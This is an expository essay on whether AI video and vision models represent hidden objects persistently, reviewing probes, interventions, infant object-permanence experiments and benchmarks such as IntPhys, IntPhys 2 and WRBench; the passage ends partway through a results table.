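# Whether AI world models represent lasting objects, and whether that amounts to belief

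## The three questions and the terms they need

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned system, or part of one, whose internal states capture what an environment is like and how it changes, well enough to predict it. The usual candidates are neural networks trained to predict video or text. Researchers who look inside these networks often find activity that tracks particular objects, but they disagree about how to interpret it.

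A simple prediction task illustrates the disagreement. A ball goes into an open box, which closes, slides across the picture and opens again, and the network has to predict what will be inside. A person watching would expect the ball. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, gave this task to V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, using computer-drawn scenes in which the box stayed shut for half a second to three seconds.

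If the network's prediction includes the ball, one can ask whether some state inside the network stood for the ball while the box was shut. The correct prediction doesn't show that it did, because the network might only have learned that boxes in such clips tend to contain balls. Xie and Alanwar therefore also tested the model on a box that had never held a ball.

Suppose there was such a state. Does the network then believe that the ball is in the box? Some philosophers would say yes if the state plays the right role in the network, while others require much more. Xie and Alanwar already use the word "belief" in naming their instrument a "belief probe". But the probe measures the share of scenes in which the network's prediction is closer to a world with the ball than to a world without it, and they add that this share is not a probability held by the model.

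Another question is how AI models compare with people. In a 2021 review of object vision in people and machines, Peters and Kriegeskorte illustrated human vision with a golden ball that passes behind a blue box. On their account, the visual system keeps the ball in an object file, a temporary record that stays attached to one object while its place and features change. They judged that the recognition networks of that time were still largely tied to the current input. If a newer network does better, we can still ask whether its likeness to a person, or to a five-month-old, gives any reason to credit it with a representation or a belief.

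### How the networks learn

V-JEPA 2 has two parts, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns the visible patches of a clip into internal codes, which are long lists of numbers. The predictor uses those codes to predict the codes for the masked patches. Training compares these predictions with the codes that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the full clip, then adjusts the connections in the network to shrink the difference. This requires no labels for the balls or the boxes, and the network doesn't have to reconstruct pixels. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than one million hours of internet video. Other video models learn from different targets. VideoMAE reconstructs the masked pixels themselves, while Nvidia's Cosmos splits video into discrete units called tokens and predicts the next one.

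Language models also learn by predicting the next token, which for them is a word or part of a word. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that came next in the text. In the ball and box example, after "She put the ball in the box, carried the box to the kitchen and opened it. Inside was the", a good predictor gives a high probability to "ball".

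None of these training targets is defined in terms of objects. If a network develops a state that tracks the ball, that is because such a state lowers its prediction error on the particular data it was trained on.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually start with a probe to find out whether a network's activity is related to the ball. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read one given fact from that activity. Researchers run the network on many clips for which they know whether the box holds a ball, record the activity, fit the probe on the activity from some of the clips and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the activity carries information about the ball. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) illustrates this sense of "carries information" with smoke, which carries information about fire.

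*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a standard review of the method, gives several reasons for caution in interpreting a successful probe. Probes can extract a surprising amount of information even from networks with random connections, so a score means little without a baseline. A powerful probe can also memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang check for this by training the probe again on randomly shuffled labels and subtracting the second score from the first. The difference tends to stay large for simple linear probes, but often does not for more complex ones. The most serious reservation is that the probe is trained separately from the network, so its success does not show whether the network uses the information the probe found. A failed probe is not conclusive either, since the information may be in a format that this kind of probe cannot read.

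Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, build a definition out of this method. (They need one: the term has no agreed meaning, as *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) also notes.) Let *w* be the actual scene with its ball and box, and let α be the camera, so that α(*w*) is the video. The first part of the network, *f*₁, turns the video into internal activity, and the second part, *f*₂, turns that activity into a prediction. Let φ(*w*) be a simple description of the scene, such as "the ball is in the box". The network contains a world model in their sense if some simple function *g* recovers this description from the internal activity:

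φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) for every scene *w*, at least to a good approximation.

The function *g* has to be simple because all the interesting computation might otherwise take place in *g*. Li and colleagues add that the model only counts as learned if no equally simple function recovers the same description from the raw input. This condition matters for the ball, because the frames from before the lid closed show it. If the ball is always red and always starts in the same corner, a linear function of the pixels could report it, so a probe that succeeds on the network's activity has found nothing that the network had to work out. Their definition is narrower in one way than the one at the head of this section, because it covers only the state of the world and not how that state changes. It is also deliberately about what is inside a network. A program that looks up every noughts-and-crosses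 position in a table predicts the next board perfectly, but they see no point in saying that it has a model of the game.

An intervention goes further than a probe because the experimenter changes the internal activity and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues describe a well-known example from 2017, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activity tracked whether the review was favourable. The network continued the text in a negative tone when they fixed that unit at zero and in a positive tone when they fixed it at one. For the ball, the experimenter would alter the supposed "ball in box" activity while the lid is shut and check whether the model then predicts an empty box.

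Interventions also have limits. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, several layers may read and write the same information, so changing it at one layer can have no effect even though the network uses it. When a change does have an effect, it may not show what the altered state represents. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of a region in the frog's brain. Biologists have known for decades that this region responds to moving dark spots and makes the frog snap at prey, but they still debate exactly what it represents.

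### When a state represents the ball

According to Poldrack's *The physics of representation*, neuroscientists usually apply the word "representation" to any systematic relation between neural activity and features of the world. Baker and colleagues consider this one of several legitimate usages, suited to some research projects but too permissive for others. The question about the ball needs a stricter usage because it concerns both whether the network has information about the ball and what it does with that information. In what follows, a representation is an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses because it carries that information, and that can be wrong.

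The possibility of error is the least obvious of these conditions. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) illustrates it with a piece of rope that triggers someone's mental representation of a snake. Suppose that somebody has removed the ball through the back of the closed box. The state that usually correlates with a ball in the box is still active, so the network predicts a ball, but the box turns out to be empty. The state seems mistaken. But if a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, this one represents "a ball that went in, whether or not it has left", and it was accurate. As Baker and colleagues point out, correlation alone leaves no room for error. For the state to be mistaken, it must serve a task, here predicting the contents of the box, and affect how the network performs that task.

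Tracking is following an object while the input contains evidence of it, and any decent video model can track the ball until the lid closes. Object permanence is treating the object as still existing, in a particular place, while nothing in the input shows it. A network that merely predicts that a ball will reappear somewhere in the picture doesn't meet this definition. Xie and Alanwar test for this with a control in which a ball rolls out of the frame at the instant an empty box closes. A network with object permanence should predict a ball in the box that closed over one and no ball in the empty box.

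A probe may also read out information that the network doesn't use. Li and colleagues show how this could happen in principle. The activity might have two parts, with information about the ball in one, while the rest of the network takes its input only from the other. Xie and Alanwar found something close to this in V-JEPA 2. A probe could detect from the encoder's codes for the closed box whether a ball was inside, but the same probe hardly ever detected a ball in the codes that the predictor filled in for the opened box.

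A code that lasts is different from an object that lasts. Traub, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations*, built a network with a fixed number of slots, each of which carries a code for one object's look and position from frame to frame. If there are more slots than objects, some stay empty. Each slot remains throughout the video whatever happens to the ball, so its presence is no evidence that the network treats the ball as still existing. Information about the ball could also pass from the codes for the place where it was last visible to the codes for the moving box. No single code would then last, but the network may still represent the ball in the right place.

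These questions matter for robotics and for safety monitoring. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a version of the model trained further on 62 hours of robot video can plan the movements of a robot arm. It plans in the learned codes, so what the robot can do depends on what those codes contain. If its predictor stopped representing objects once a lid closed over them, the robot might struggle with drawers and closed hands but do well with everything in view. Xie and Alanwar did not test the robot version, so whether it has this fault is unknown. A safety monitor that reads internal states is meant to detect what a model represents as true, but it can pick up something else instead. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Levinstein and Herrmann's test of probes meant to identify which sentences a language model represents as true. The probes did badly on negated sentences,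 even after training on the positive versions and on other negations, probably because they had learned to detect a feature that only accompanied truth in the training examples. Even with an accurate probe, a monitor for the ball could fail by reporting the ball from the encoder while the predictor operates as if the box were empty.

### The infant experiment

Most tests of object permanence in networks borrow their method from developmental psychology. Jean Piaget observed that infants do not search for a fully hidden toy until they are about nine months old, and concluded that for younger infants an object out of sight no longer exists. His critics replied that lifting a cloth to grasp a toy takes two coordinated actions, and that young infants might fail at the coordination. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman therefore looked for a test that required no reaching (*Object permanence in five-month-old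 infants*, 1985).

Twenty-one infants, with an average age of five months and twelve days, sat on a parent's lap in front of a wooden screen hinged to the floor of a small stage. The screen swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until the infant lost interest, meaning that looking time over three trials in a row had dropped by at least half from its starting level. The experimenters then put a bright yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it after 120 degrees and came down again. In the impossible event, the screen continued through the full 180 degrees and, on its return, revealed the box in the same place. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror and a second, identical stage without a box.

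The infants had already seen the full swing many times, so an infant for whom the box has ceased to exist should find the shorter swing more interesting. An infant who still takes account of the box should look longer at the full swing, which the box should have made impossible. Two observers, who could see the infant's face but not the stage, pressed a button for as long as the infant was looking.

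The infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials, regardless of which event came first (F(1,83) = 13.66, p = 0.0004). They might have just liked the bigger movement, so Baillargeon and colleagues tested 22 other infants with the box off to one side, where both swings were possible. This group showed no overall preference (p = 0.42), although those who saw the full swing first did look longer at it on the first pair of trials. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds understand that a hidden object continues to exist in its place, and that one solid object cannot pass through another. A follow-up, *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987), found the same preference at four and a half months, and at three and a half months among the infants who lost interest quickly in the first phase.

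This way of testing is called violation of expectation. The experimenter compares responses to a possible event and a matched impossible one. Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) stress in *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning* that this comparison is informative only with the right controls. For a network, prediction error replaces looking time as the measure. The IntPhys benchmark, for instance, pairs possible with impossible clips and counts how often the model's error is higher for the impossible one.

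In the 1985 experiment, the yellow box stayed where it was, so an infant who remembered its last view of the box would have had the location right. The ball in the box moves while nobody can see it, so its expected place has to move with the container. Psychologists also dispute what an infant's longer looking reveals about what the infant has in mind. The 1985 paper itself goes from what the infants "expected" to what they "understand", and then to their "belief in object permanence".

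## The view that trained networks represent lasting objects

Proponents of this view expect training on prediction to favour codes for objects. Things in ordinary video mostly keep their shape and colour, move along unbroken paths and reappear after being hidden. A network that fills in missing parts of such video could learn a separate rule for every arrangement of patches, but a code for "red ball, moving left, now behind the box" would work for all of them. Proponents also say that researchers do find such codes when they look for them, and that interfering with the codes changes what the network does.

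Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, make this argument for V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. Like its successor, V-JEPA predicts learned codes instead of pixels. They hypothesise that these codes implicitly capture the structure and motion of objects, even though the designers built in no outlines or positions. They also challenge the core knowledge hypothesis in psychology, which holds that people have innate or very early systems specialised for objects, space and number. If a general-purpose network can learn object permanence from video, they argue, such understanding does not have to be hardwired.

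### Prediction error as surprise

Garrido and colleagues test V-JEPA by violation of expectation. The network receives the first *C* frames of a short window, and its predictor produces codes for the next *M* frames. The slowly updated copy of the encoder then computes codes for the frames that actually followed. The "surprise" at time *t* is the distance between the two sets of codes:

*S*ₜ = ‖ predicted codes − codes of the frames that followed ‖₁

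The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. The window slides through the clip two frames at a time, and the clip's score is the average of these values.

Their main test set, IntPhys, consists of simple computer-drawn scenes from 2019. The two clips in a pair are identical except for one event. In one clip a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again, and in the other it never reappears. Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. IntPhys groups the clips in fours, so that an ending which is impossible after one beginning is possible after another. A network that merely finds an empty stage easier to predict than a stage with a ball on it would therefore get one pair right and the other wrong.

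The largest V-JEPA got 98% of the IntPhys pairs right, but only 66% on the simulated scenes of GRASP and 62% on the filmed scenes of InfLevel-lab. To test each physical principle separately, Garrido and colleagues trained five copies of a somewhat smaller version on tutorial videos and compared them with 20 networks with random connections. On object permanence, the trained copies averaged 85.7% on IntPhys, against 51.4% for the random networks, 70.7% against 54.1% on GRASP, and 72.1% against 52.5% on InfLevel-lab. Training on just 128 hours of unique video was enough to score above 70% on every principle in IntPhys. But the trained copies did not reliably beat the random networks on solidity or collisions. This is odd compared with the infants of 1985, whose longer looking at the full swing of the screen depended on solidity as well as permanence.

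A model could detect a ball vanishing in full view just by tracking it, so violations hidden behind a screen are the most important test of object permanence. The private test set of IntPhys separates hidden violations from visible ones. When clips were judged in pairs, one possible and one impossible, the largest V-JEPA was wrong on 0.56% of the hidden permanence violations, while people recruited online were wrong on 15%. The task is harder when each clip is judged alone. The error rate is then the chance that a possible clip scores as more surprising than an impossible one. For the largest V-JEPA, it was 8% for visible violations and 28% for hidden ones, compared with 18% and 30% for people. The smaller V-JEPA was close to guessing on hidden violations, with an error rate of 48%.

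These are best-case figures, because Garrido and colleagues chose the number of context frames that worked best for each principle or, on IntPhys, took the lowest surprise over several context lengths. They argue that this tests whether the network has the necessary information at all, and report that V-JEPA performs only slightly worse with one fixed setting.

Garrido and colleagues ran three other models for comparison. VideoMAEv2 predicts pixels, like the original VideoMAE. Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro are language models that accept video, so they had to identify in words which of two clips was impossible. All three did only slightly better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting in a learned space of codes is what matters, though they allow that other kinds of model might also succeed.

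### Longer gaps and more realistic scenes

With V-JEPA close to the ceiling on IntPhys, several of the same researchers built a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,416 clips of about ten seconds, made in a game engine with realistic light, shadows and textures. In every clip something goes out of sight, either behind another object or because the camera moves, and it tends to stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks. The clips again come in fours. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Bordes and colleagues report for IntPhys and for two parts of IntPhys 2.

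| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The people in this comparison had a harder task than the models. After watching ten clips of possible events to get used to the simulator, they rated single clips from "completely implausible" to "very plausible", and the majority view of three raters was taken as the human answer. The video models did even worse when they had to classify clips one at a time. On the permanence scenes alone, V-JEPA reached 63% with a fixed camera and 68% with a moving one, while people reached 100% and 99%. Bordes and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such subsets, which are small. They also report each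 model's best run for each column of the main set, so the models' scores there are, if anything, too high. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The results on the old benchmark, IntPhys, also pose a difficulty for the earlier study. Bordes and colleagues class Cosmos with the pixel predictors, because its codes come from a system built to regenerate the picture, yet it scores within two points of V-JEPA 2. A network may therefore be able to learn what it needs for simple scenes without predicting in a space like V-JEPA's.

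Defenders can attribute the drop to limited memory, which Bordes and colleagues also name as a notable factor. Models of this kind take in as few as 16 frames at a time. In the IntPhys test, V-JEPA received 7.5 frames per second, so each window lasted about two seconds. If a ball disappears in one window and should return in another, no prediction draws on both events. Sampling frames further apart lengthens the window but makes the motion jerky. On this account, IntPhys 2 scores reflect the length of the window more than the quality of the codes.

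This is a fair defence of the codes, but accepting it means giving up part of the claim. V-JEPA processes each window separately, so it has no state that could keep track of the ball from one window to the next. At best, it can infer where the hidden ball is while frames showing the ball remain in the input. Realism also can't explain the whole drop, because V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 scored only 52% and 54% on the easy part of IntPhys 2, which has plain scenes and brightly coloured shapes.

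Another defence is that the networks contain the relevant information but prediction error is a poor measure of it. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 604 labelled clips from IntPhys 2 and tested them on 51 new scenes. A scene counted as correct only if both possible clips scored as more plausible than both impossible ones, which a random ranking achieves one time in six. The most powerful probe reached 73.9% with VideoMAE, 66.0% with V-JEPA 2 and 58.8% with VideoMAEv2, whose prediction error had hardly separated the possible clips from the impossible ones.

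Activity in these networks therefore differs between possible and impossible events, but it is less clear how much the networks themselves contribute to detecting the violation. The successful probe reads the codes for all parts of the clip and has its own attention layers, so it can compare the moments before and after the ball disappears and may detect the violation on its own. Simple linear probes scored between 31% and 51%. Punzo and colleagues say that their results concern what a probe can recover, not what the models use, and they advise against comparing their scores with published ones.

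### Which patches belong to one object

A surprise score is computed from the network's output, so it does not show what inside the network represents the ball. Research on still images has gone further on this question. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small square patches and computes a code for each, which it revises from layer to layer. A mug usually covers many patches, so to treat it as one thing, the network must encode that those patches belong together. Psychologists use the term "binding" for joining features into one object, and some cognitive scientists have doubted that transformers can do it without a purpose-built mechanism.

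Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to tell from the codes of two patches whether both lie on the same object. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted features of the two codes, did poorly, since it cannot check whether they match. The best probe multiplies the codes with each other:

score = σ(*x*ᵀ*W*₁ᵀ*W*₂*y* + *b*)

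Here *x* and *y* are the two codes, and *W*₁ and *W*₂ project them into a space with far fewer dimensions. The product is large when the projections line up, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The form of the probe matters because attention, which lets each patch in a transformer take in information from other patches, also relies on products of this kind. The network could therefore read the same signal as the probe.

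The probe was right for 90.2% of pairs of patches with DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained without labels. Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6%, since most pairs lie on different objects. The probe reached 82.9% with CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and only 76.3% with MAE, which reconstructs masked pixels. Because the networks have similar designs, Li and colleagues infer that networks acquire binding through particular kinds of training.

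This supports the claim that codes for objects can emerge without anyone building them in. It fits less well with the claim that prediction produces them. Of these networks, MAE has the training task closest to filling in what is missing, but it has the weakest signal. DINOv2 learns largely by making its codes agree across altered views of the same picture. Predicting codes, as V-JEPA does, might favour binding more than predicting pixels does, but the comparison did not include V-JEPA.

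The probe might also have learned to recognise kinds of object instead of individuals, since a dog patch and a chair patch never belong to the same object. To test this, Li and colleagues made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the signal separated the cars from one another. In the later layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars together, losing much of the distinction between individuals.

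They then altered the signal at layer 18 by shuffling the part of each patch's code that the probe reads among the patches of the picture. When they retrained small networks to outline individual objects from the altered codes, the overlap with the correct outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they instead moved each patch's signal to the average for its true object, the overlap rose to 37.0%. Shuffling also made DINOv2 worse at the task it was trained on, raising its training loss from 0.618 to 0.675.

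That is better evidence than a probe alone can give. Still, Li and colleagues state that they have not established that binding affects performance on further tasks. They also assume that the probe divides each code cleanly into what the patch looks like and which object it belongs to. If it does not, shuffling also scrambles colour or texture, which could itself make the outlines worse. They found that patches attend more to other patches with a high same-object score, but the correlations in the middle layers were modest, at 0.16 and 0.20.

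Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, ask where the signal comes from. One cue people use is continuity, since edges that join into a smooth curve probably belong to one thing. The researchers trained the same kind of probe on pairs of identical blobs, which it could not tell apart by colour or shape. They then broke the outlines by rotating each patch in place or shuffling the patches within an object. Across several vision transformers, the probe regularly did better on the intact blobs, but it stayed far above chance on the broken ones, so continuity is only one cue among others, such as closeness.

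Tartaglini and Lepori also traced the cue to particular attention heads, units within a layer that each direct attention in their own way. They slid one patch of a blob's edge in and out of line and looked for heads that attended to it most when the curve was complete. Most of these heads were in the first four layers. When they replaced the output of each of the top five heads with its average, probe accuracy generally fell more for intact blobs than for broken ones. This intervention shows part of how the network builds the same-object signal, but they measured its effect only on the probe, not on anything the network does with the signal.

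### Steering a judgement about physics

Changing a code and checking whether the network's judgement changes too is a more direct test of whether the code matters. Alam (2026) reports such a test on VideoMAE in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, which builds on a layer-by-layer study of motion codes by Joseph and colleagues. Alam trained a linear probe to separate possible from impossible IntPhys clips, and it did best at layer 5 of 12, where it scored 70.1%. Alam then added a multiple of the direction defined by the probe's weights to the code of every patch. Shifting the codes five units one way raised the probability of "impossible" to 1.0 for the test clips, and shifting them the other way lowered it to nearly 0. Alam concludes that physical reasoning in VideoMAE can be steered as well as read.

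The trouble is that VideoMAE does not give judgements about physics, so the "judgement" here is the output of the probe. Let *w* be the probe's weights, *b* its constant and *f* the average activity at layer 5. The probe's score before its final squashing step is *w*·*f* + *b*. The push adds α times *w*/‖*w*‖ to *f*, and the score becomes

*w*·*f* + *b* + α‖*w*‖

A large enough α will therefore flip the probe's answer whatever the network represents, even if the probe was trained on meaningless labels. Alam also found that pushes at layers 6 to 11 had no effect. The probe reads layer 5, so activity in later layers cannot change its answer, but Alam interprets the result as showing where the physics is located.

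The pushes at layers 0 to 4 are more informative. They also flipped the answers, which means the change survived the layers in between. But the experiment has not shown any effect on what VideoMAE produces. One test would be to push the activity while a ball is behind a screen and see whether the network fills in the masked frames without the ball. Alam leaves decoding steered activity into video to future work.

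### A slot for each object

Some researchers don't wait for a general network to develop codes for objects and build a place for them instead. Loci-Looped, the slot network of Traub and colleagues, is the clearest example because it has a mechanism for objects that are out of sight. At each frame every slot has two versions of its object's code. The encoder computes an observed version from the picture, and a prediction module computes an imagined version from the slot's previous state. A gate mixes them:

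*G* = α*G*(observed) + (1 − α)*G*(imagined)

*G* describes the object's appearance, and a second equation of the same form, with its own α, does the same for its position. When α is 1 the slot uses only the picture, and when α is 0 it uses only its own prediction, which then becomes the starting point for the next one. This is the loop in the name. A small network sets α for each slot from the two versions, the last position and an estimate of how much of the object is hidden. Training also adds a small penalty whenever a gate opens, so the network learns to use few observations.

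Traub and colleagues trained it to predict the next frame of 1,000 synthetic videos. In the test, one or two objects passed behind a large screen and were hidden for about ten frames on average. While they were hidden, the slots took 99.2% of their content from imagination. Of the slots that had picked up an object beforehand, 96.6% still had its position right to within 10% when the object left the scene. The figure was 7.4% for a version trained without the inner loop and 3.2% for SAVi, another slot model, so having a slot for each object is evidently not enough to keep track of hidden objects.

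In a further test, one object never came out from behind the screen. When it should have reappeared, the error for its slot was higher than in the normal case, though only just significantly (p = 0.047). The error was clearly higher than normal when the screen fell over and revealed nothing there (p < 0.001). Between those two moments, Loci-Looped tended to keep the object's predicted position behind the screen. Its training had included no objects that vanished for good.

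Loci-Looped comes closer to a representation in the strict sense than the other networks in this section. Its estimate of the hidden object's position can be read off, removing the loop ruins the tracking, and the parked object is a clear case of error. But much of this comes from the design. The slots are built in, Traub and colleagues supply a picture of the empty background, and training penalises changes in each slot's look and position from one frame to the next, which favours things that stay the same. Still, the researchers dropped an earlier version's training term that directly rewarded permanence, and unlike the builders of PLATO, an earlier object-based model, they did not supply the outlines of the objects. The network had to learn when to close the gate and how a hidden object moves.

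The lesson for general networks is therefore limited. Loci-Looped shows that a network can learn to keep representing hidden objects by predicting the next frame, if it has somewhere to store those representations and a way to run without input. This gives no reason to think that V-JEPA or DINOv2 has developed anything equivalent. If anything, the failure of the version without the loop suggests that a network needs more than the right training target. Traub and colleagues had also tested Loci-Looped only on simple scenes, not yet on real-world video.

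### Objects out of sight

Apart from Loci-Looped, most of this evidence is not about where a hidden object is. The binding experiments use still pictures, and their probes compare visible patches. The physics benchmarks do hide objects, but they give only one score for each clip or scene. A high score for the clip in which the ball fails to return could come from a state that still represented the ball behind the screen, or from a general expectation that something will emerge at the edge of a screen shortly after something has gone behind it.

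Garrido and colleagues have their own doubts about this. V-JEPA often did best with only two frames of context and a long stretch to predict. They suggest that if a red ball is in view when prediction begins, the predicted codes may still include it many frames later. If the ball appeared early in the context and then disappeared, they think the model may have difficulty predicting its return. An experiment could settle this by hiding the ball before prediction begins and checking what position the predicted codes encode for it, as in Xie and Alanwar's closed-box test of V-JEPA 2.

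## The view that networks follow appearances instead of objects

A network can predict that a ball will come out from behind a screen even if it has only learned how coloured patches usually move in videos. Sceptics think that trained networks mostly work this way. They accept that probes find information about motion and impossible events in a network's activity, but they think this information is about how scenes tend to look, and that only a human observer would describe it in terms of objects.

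### Codes without a physics engine

A computer game stores a ball as an object with a position and a velocity. It updates these at every step, whether or not the ball is on the screen, and draws the picture from them. Some cognitive scientists believe people have an "intuitive physics engine" that works in much the same way. Others believe people rely on shortcuts and rules for particular kinds of situations. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such an engine in video networks.

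Joseph and colleagues ran probes on every layer of the encoder in three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and in VideoMAEv2. The first probes classified IntPhys clips as possible or impossible. In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. About a third of the way through the encoder, it jumped to between 85% and 95%, at the same depth for violations of permanence, shape and continuity. The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller versions did not show it reliably. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell towards the output. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the last layers serve the training task, which does not necessarily require them to preserve information about objects.

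To find out what the networks encode about motion, they made short clips of a single ball rolling in a straight line, in eight directions and at seven speeds, and other clips in which the ball accelerated from rest. They then compared the networks with a physics engine on five points.

Probes could read acceleration from the networks as early as velocity, whereas a physics engine that works out acceleration from changes in velocity should have velocity first. The networks also seemed to handle speed and direction separately, because probes could read speed from the earliest layers but direction only from about a third of the way through. The usual kind of engine instead stores velocity as a horizontal and a vertical part. Neither result is much evidence about whether the networks represent objects, because a program could store speed and angle, or measure acceleration directly, and still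 keep a record of every ball.

The next comparison is more relevant. An engine uses the same variables for every task, so the code for a ball's direction should also play a part in judging whether an event is possible. Joseph and colleagues identified the dimensions of activity that their direction probes relied on, and measured how much of the space used by the possible-or-impossible probes lay within them. Even randomly chosen dimensions overlap to some extent. If the direction probes use *k* of the network's *d* dimensions, the overlap to expect by chance is

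*k*/*d*

At layer 8 of the smallest V-JEPA 2 in the study, the direction probes used 136 of 1,024 dimensions, so the overlap expected by chance was 13.3%. The measured overlap was 12.9%. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network does not reuse its code for direction when it separates possible from impossible events.

An engine also needs only one or two numbers to store a direction. To count the dimensions the network uses, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe on the network's activity, removed the dimensions it relied on, and trained another on what was left, repeating this until the probes failed. The network used roughly 40 to 50 dimensions for direction at the depth of the jump and up to 80 near the output.

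Changing the encoded direction was correspondingly hard. The researchers altered the activity so that every clip would read as a ball moving at the same angle, then checked the result with a separate probe not used in the change. At first, this probe's readings were 83 degrees from the target angle on average. They were still more than 50 degrees away when the researchers altered activity along the dimensions of one to five probes, but came within 12 degrees with the dimensions of twenty. In language models, by contrast, pushing the activity along a single line can often change even complex behaviour, such as refusing a request.

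Lastly, an engine has a separate record for each object. In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, information about direction was split into fragments tied to particular places in the picture. After the jump, a probe could read the direction from individual patches across the picture, and a probe trained on one half of the frame also worked on the other. Joseph and colleagues conclude from these findings that the networks use distributed codes suited to particular tasks, which they take to favour the shortcut theories of intuitive physics.

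Those who think networks represent objects can accept these findings. The number of dimensions in a code describes how a network stores information, and a code spread across many dimensions can still represent a ball. Joseph and colleagues point out that the visual cortex of primates also encodes the direction of motion in a large population of cells, each tuned to its own angle. That is hardly a reason to deny that monkeys perceive objects. The steering experiment also suggests that the many dimensions work together, since changing them jointly moved the reading smoothly towards a new angle.

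The lack of overlap between V-JEPA 2's codes for a ball's direction and for impossible events is also weaker evidence than it looks. Because IntPhys balances its clips, direction alone doesn't distinguish possible from impossible versions, and there is no reason to expect a probe for impossible events to rely on it. A physics engine that compared each ball's path with the path it had predicted could store the result separately from the direction, and its two codes might then overlap no more than V-JEPA 2's.

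The spread across patches is hard to interpret because each clip contains only one ball. "The ball is moving left" and "the movement in this clip is leftward" are then equally accurate, so the network does not have to connect the movement with a particular object. Scenes with several objects can separate these descriptions. Joseph and colleagues trained probes for individual objects in CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding blocks, cylinders and balls. Each object's direction became readable at the same depth as before, but these probes explained much less of the variation than the probes for the single ball.

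An experiment on attention gives sceptics better support. In the layers around the jump, Joseph and colleagues stopped patches from attending to anything within three time steps of their own, in an eight-step clip. The possible-or-impossible probe's accuracy dropped from 78.3% to 51.9%, close to guessing, while accuracy on photographs of objects fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. The network seems to detect impossible events by comparing moments that are fairly close together, as it would if it followed appearances. But the comparisons must reach beyond neighbouring steps, because the probe's accuracy was still 76.4% when the researchers blocked only attention within the same step and to adjacent ones.

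These results are evidence against the encoders containing anything like a game engine, but a network might follow objects without one. The results also apply only to encoders that learn by filling in masked video. Models that generate video may work differently, and researchers can check their output more directly.

### When the camera looks away

A game engine keeps events going when the player turns away. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether video generators do the same. These models produce video from text, a picture or an existing clip, and a growing number of researchers treat them as world models. In one test, the starting picture shows a cat on a bedroom floor, and the prompt says that the cat jumps onto the bed. The camera turns away and then comes back. If the event continued off camera, the cat should be on the bed.

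In practice the cat may still be on the floor, or it may be missing, doubled or somewhere unexpected. Sometimes the camera never turns away, so the clip gives no evidence about what happens out of view. WRBench, Lu and colleagues' benchmark, therefore scores each clip in stages. It first measures whether the camera moved as requested and whether the picture stayed intact, without cuts or collapsing shapes. It then scores the target's position and state while the target is in view. The last two stages check whether the target went out of view and came back in a recognisable form and, if so, whether its position and state fit the event.

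The final score covers only clips that pass this check. In the notation of Lu and colleagues, a clip counts if

*R* = *H* ∧ *U* ∧ *J*

where *H* means that the target was hidden for a while, *U* that it came back into view and *J* that there is enough to judge it by. If any of the three is missing, the clip gets no score for the return, neither a pass nor a fail. Otherwise a generator could do well by keeping the camera on the cat. Of the 9,600 clips that Lu and colleagues collected from 23 generators, only 2,073 qualified.

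A model that takes both video and text scores each clip by answering yes-or-no questions about it. If a question describes the right outcome, its score is the probability the model gives to "yes", and if it describes a wrong outcome, its score is one minus that probability. The clip's score is the average over all its questions, so a score of 0.62 does not mean that 62% of the cats were on the bed.

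The table gives the results for some of the generators.

| Generator | Clips with a return to judge | State score in view | State score on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen3C | 73.0% | 0.558 | 0.640 |
| HyDRA | 33.2% | 0.500 | 0.445 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1, large | 18.2% | 0.530 | 0.621 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1, small | 13.8% | 0.513 | 0.657 |
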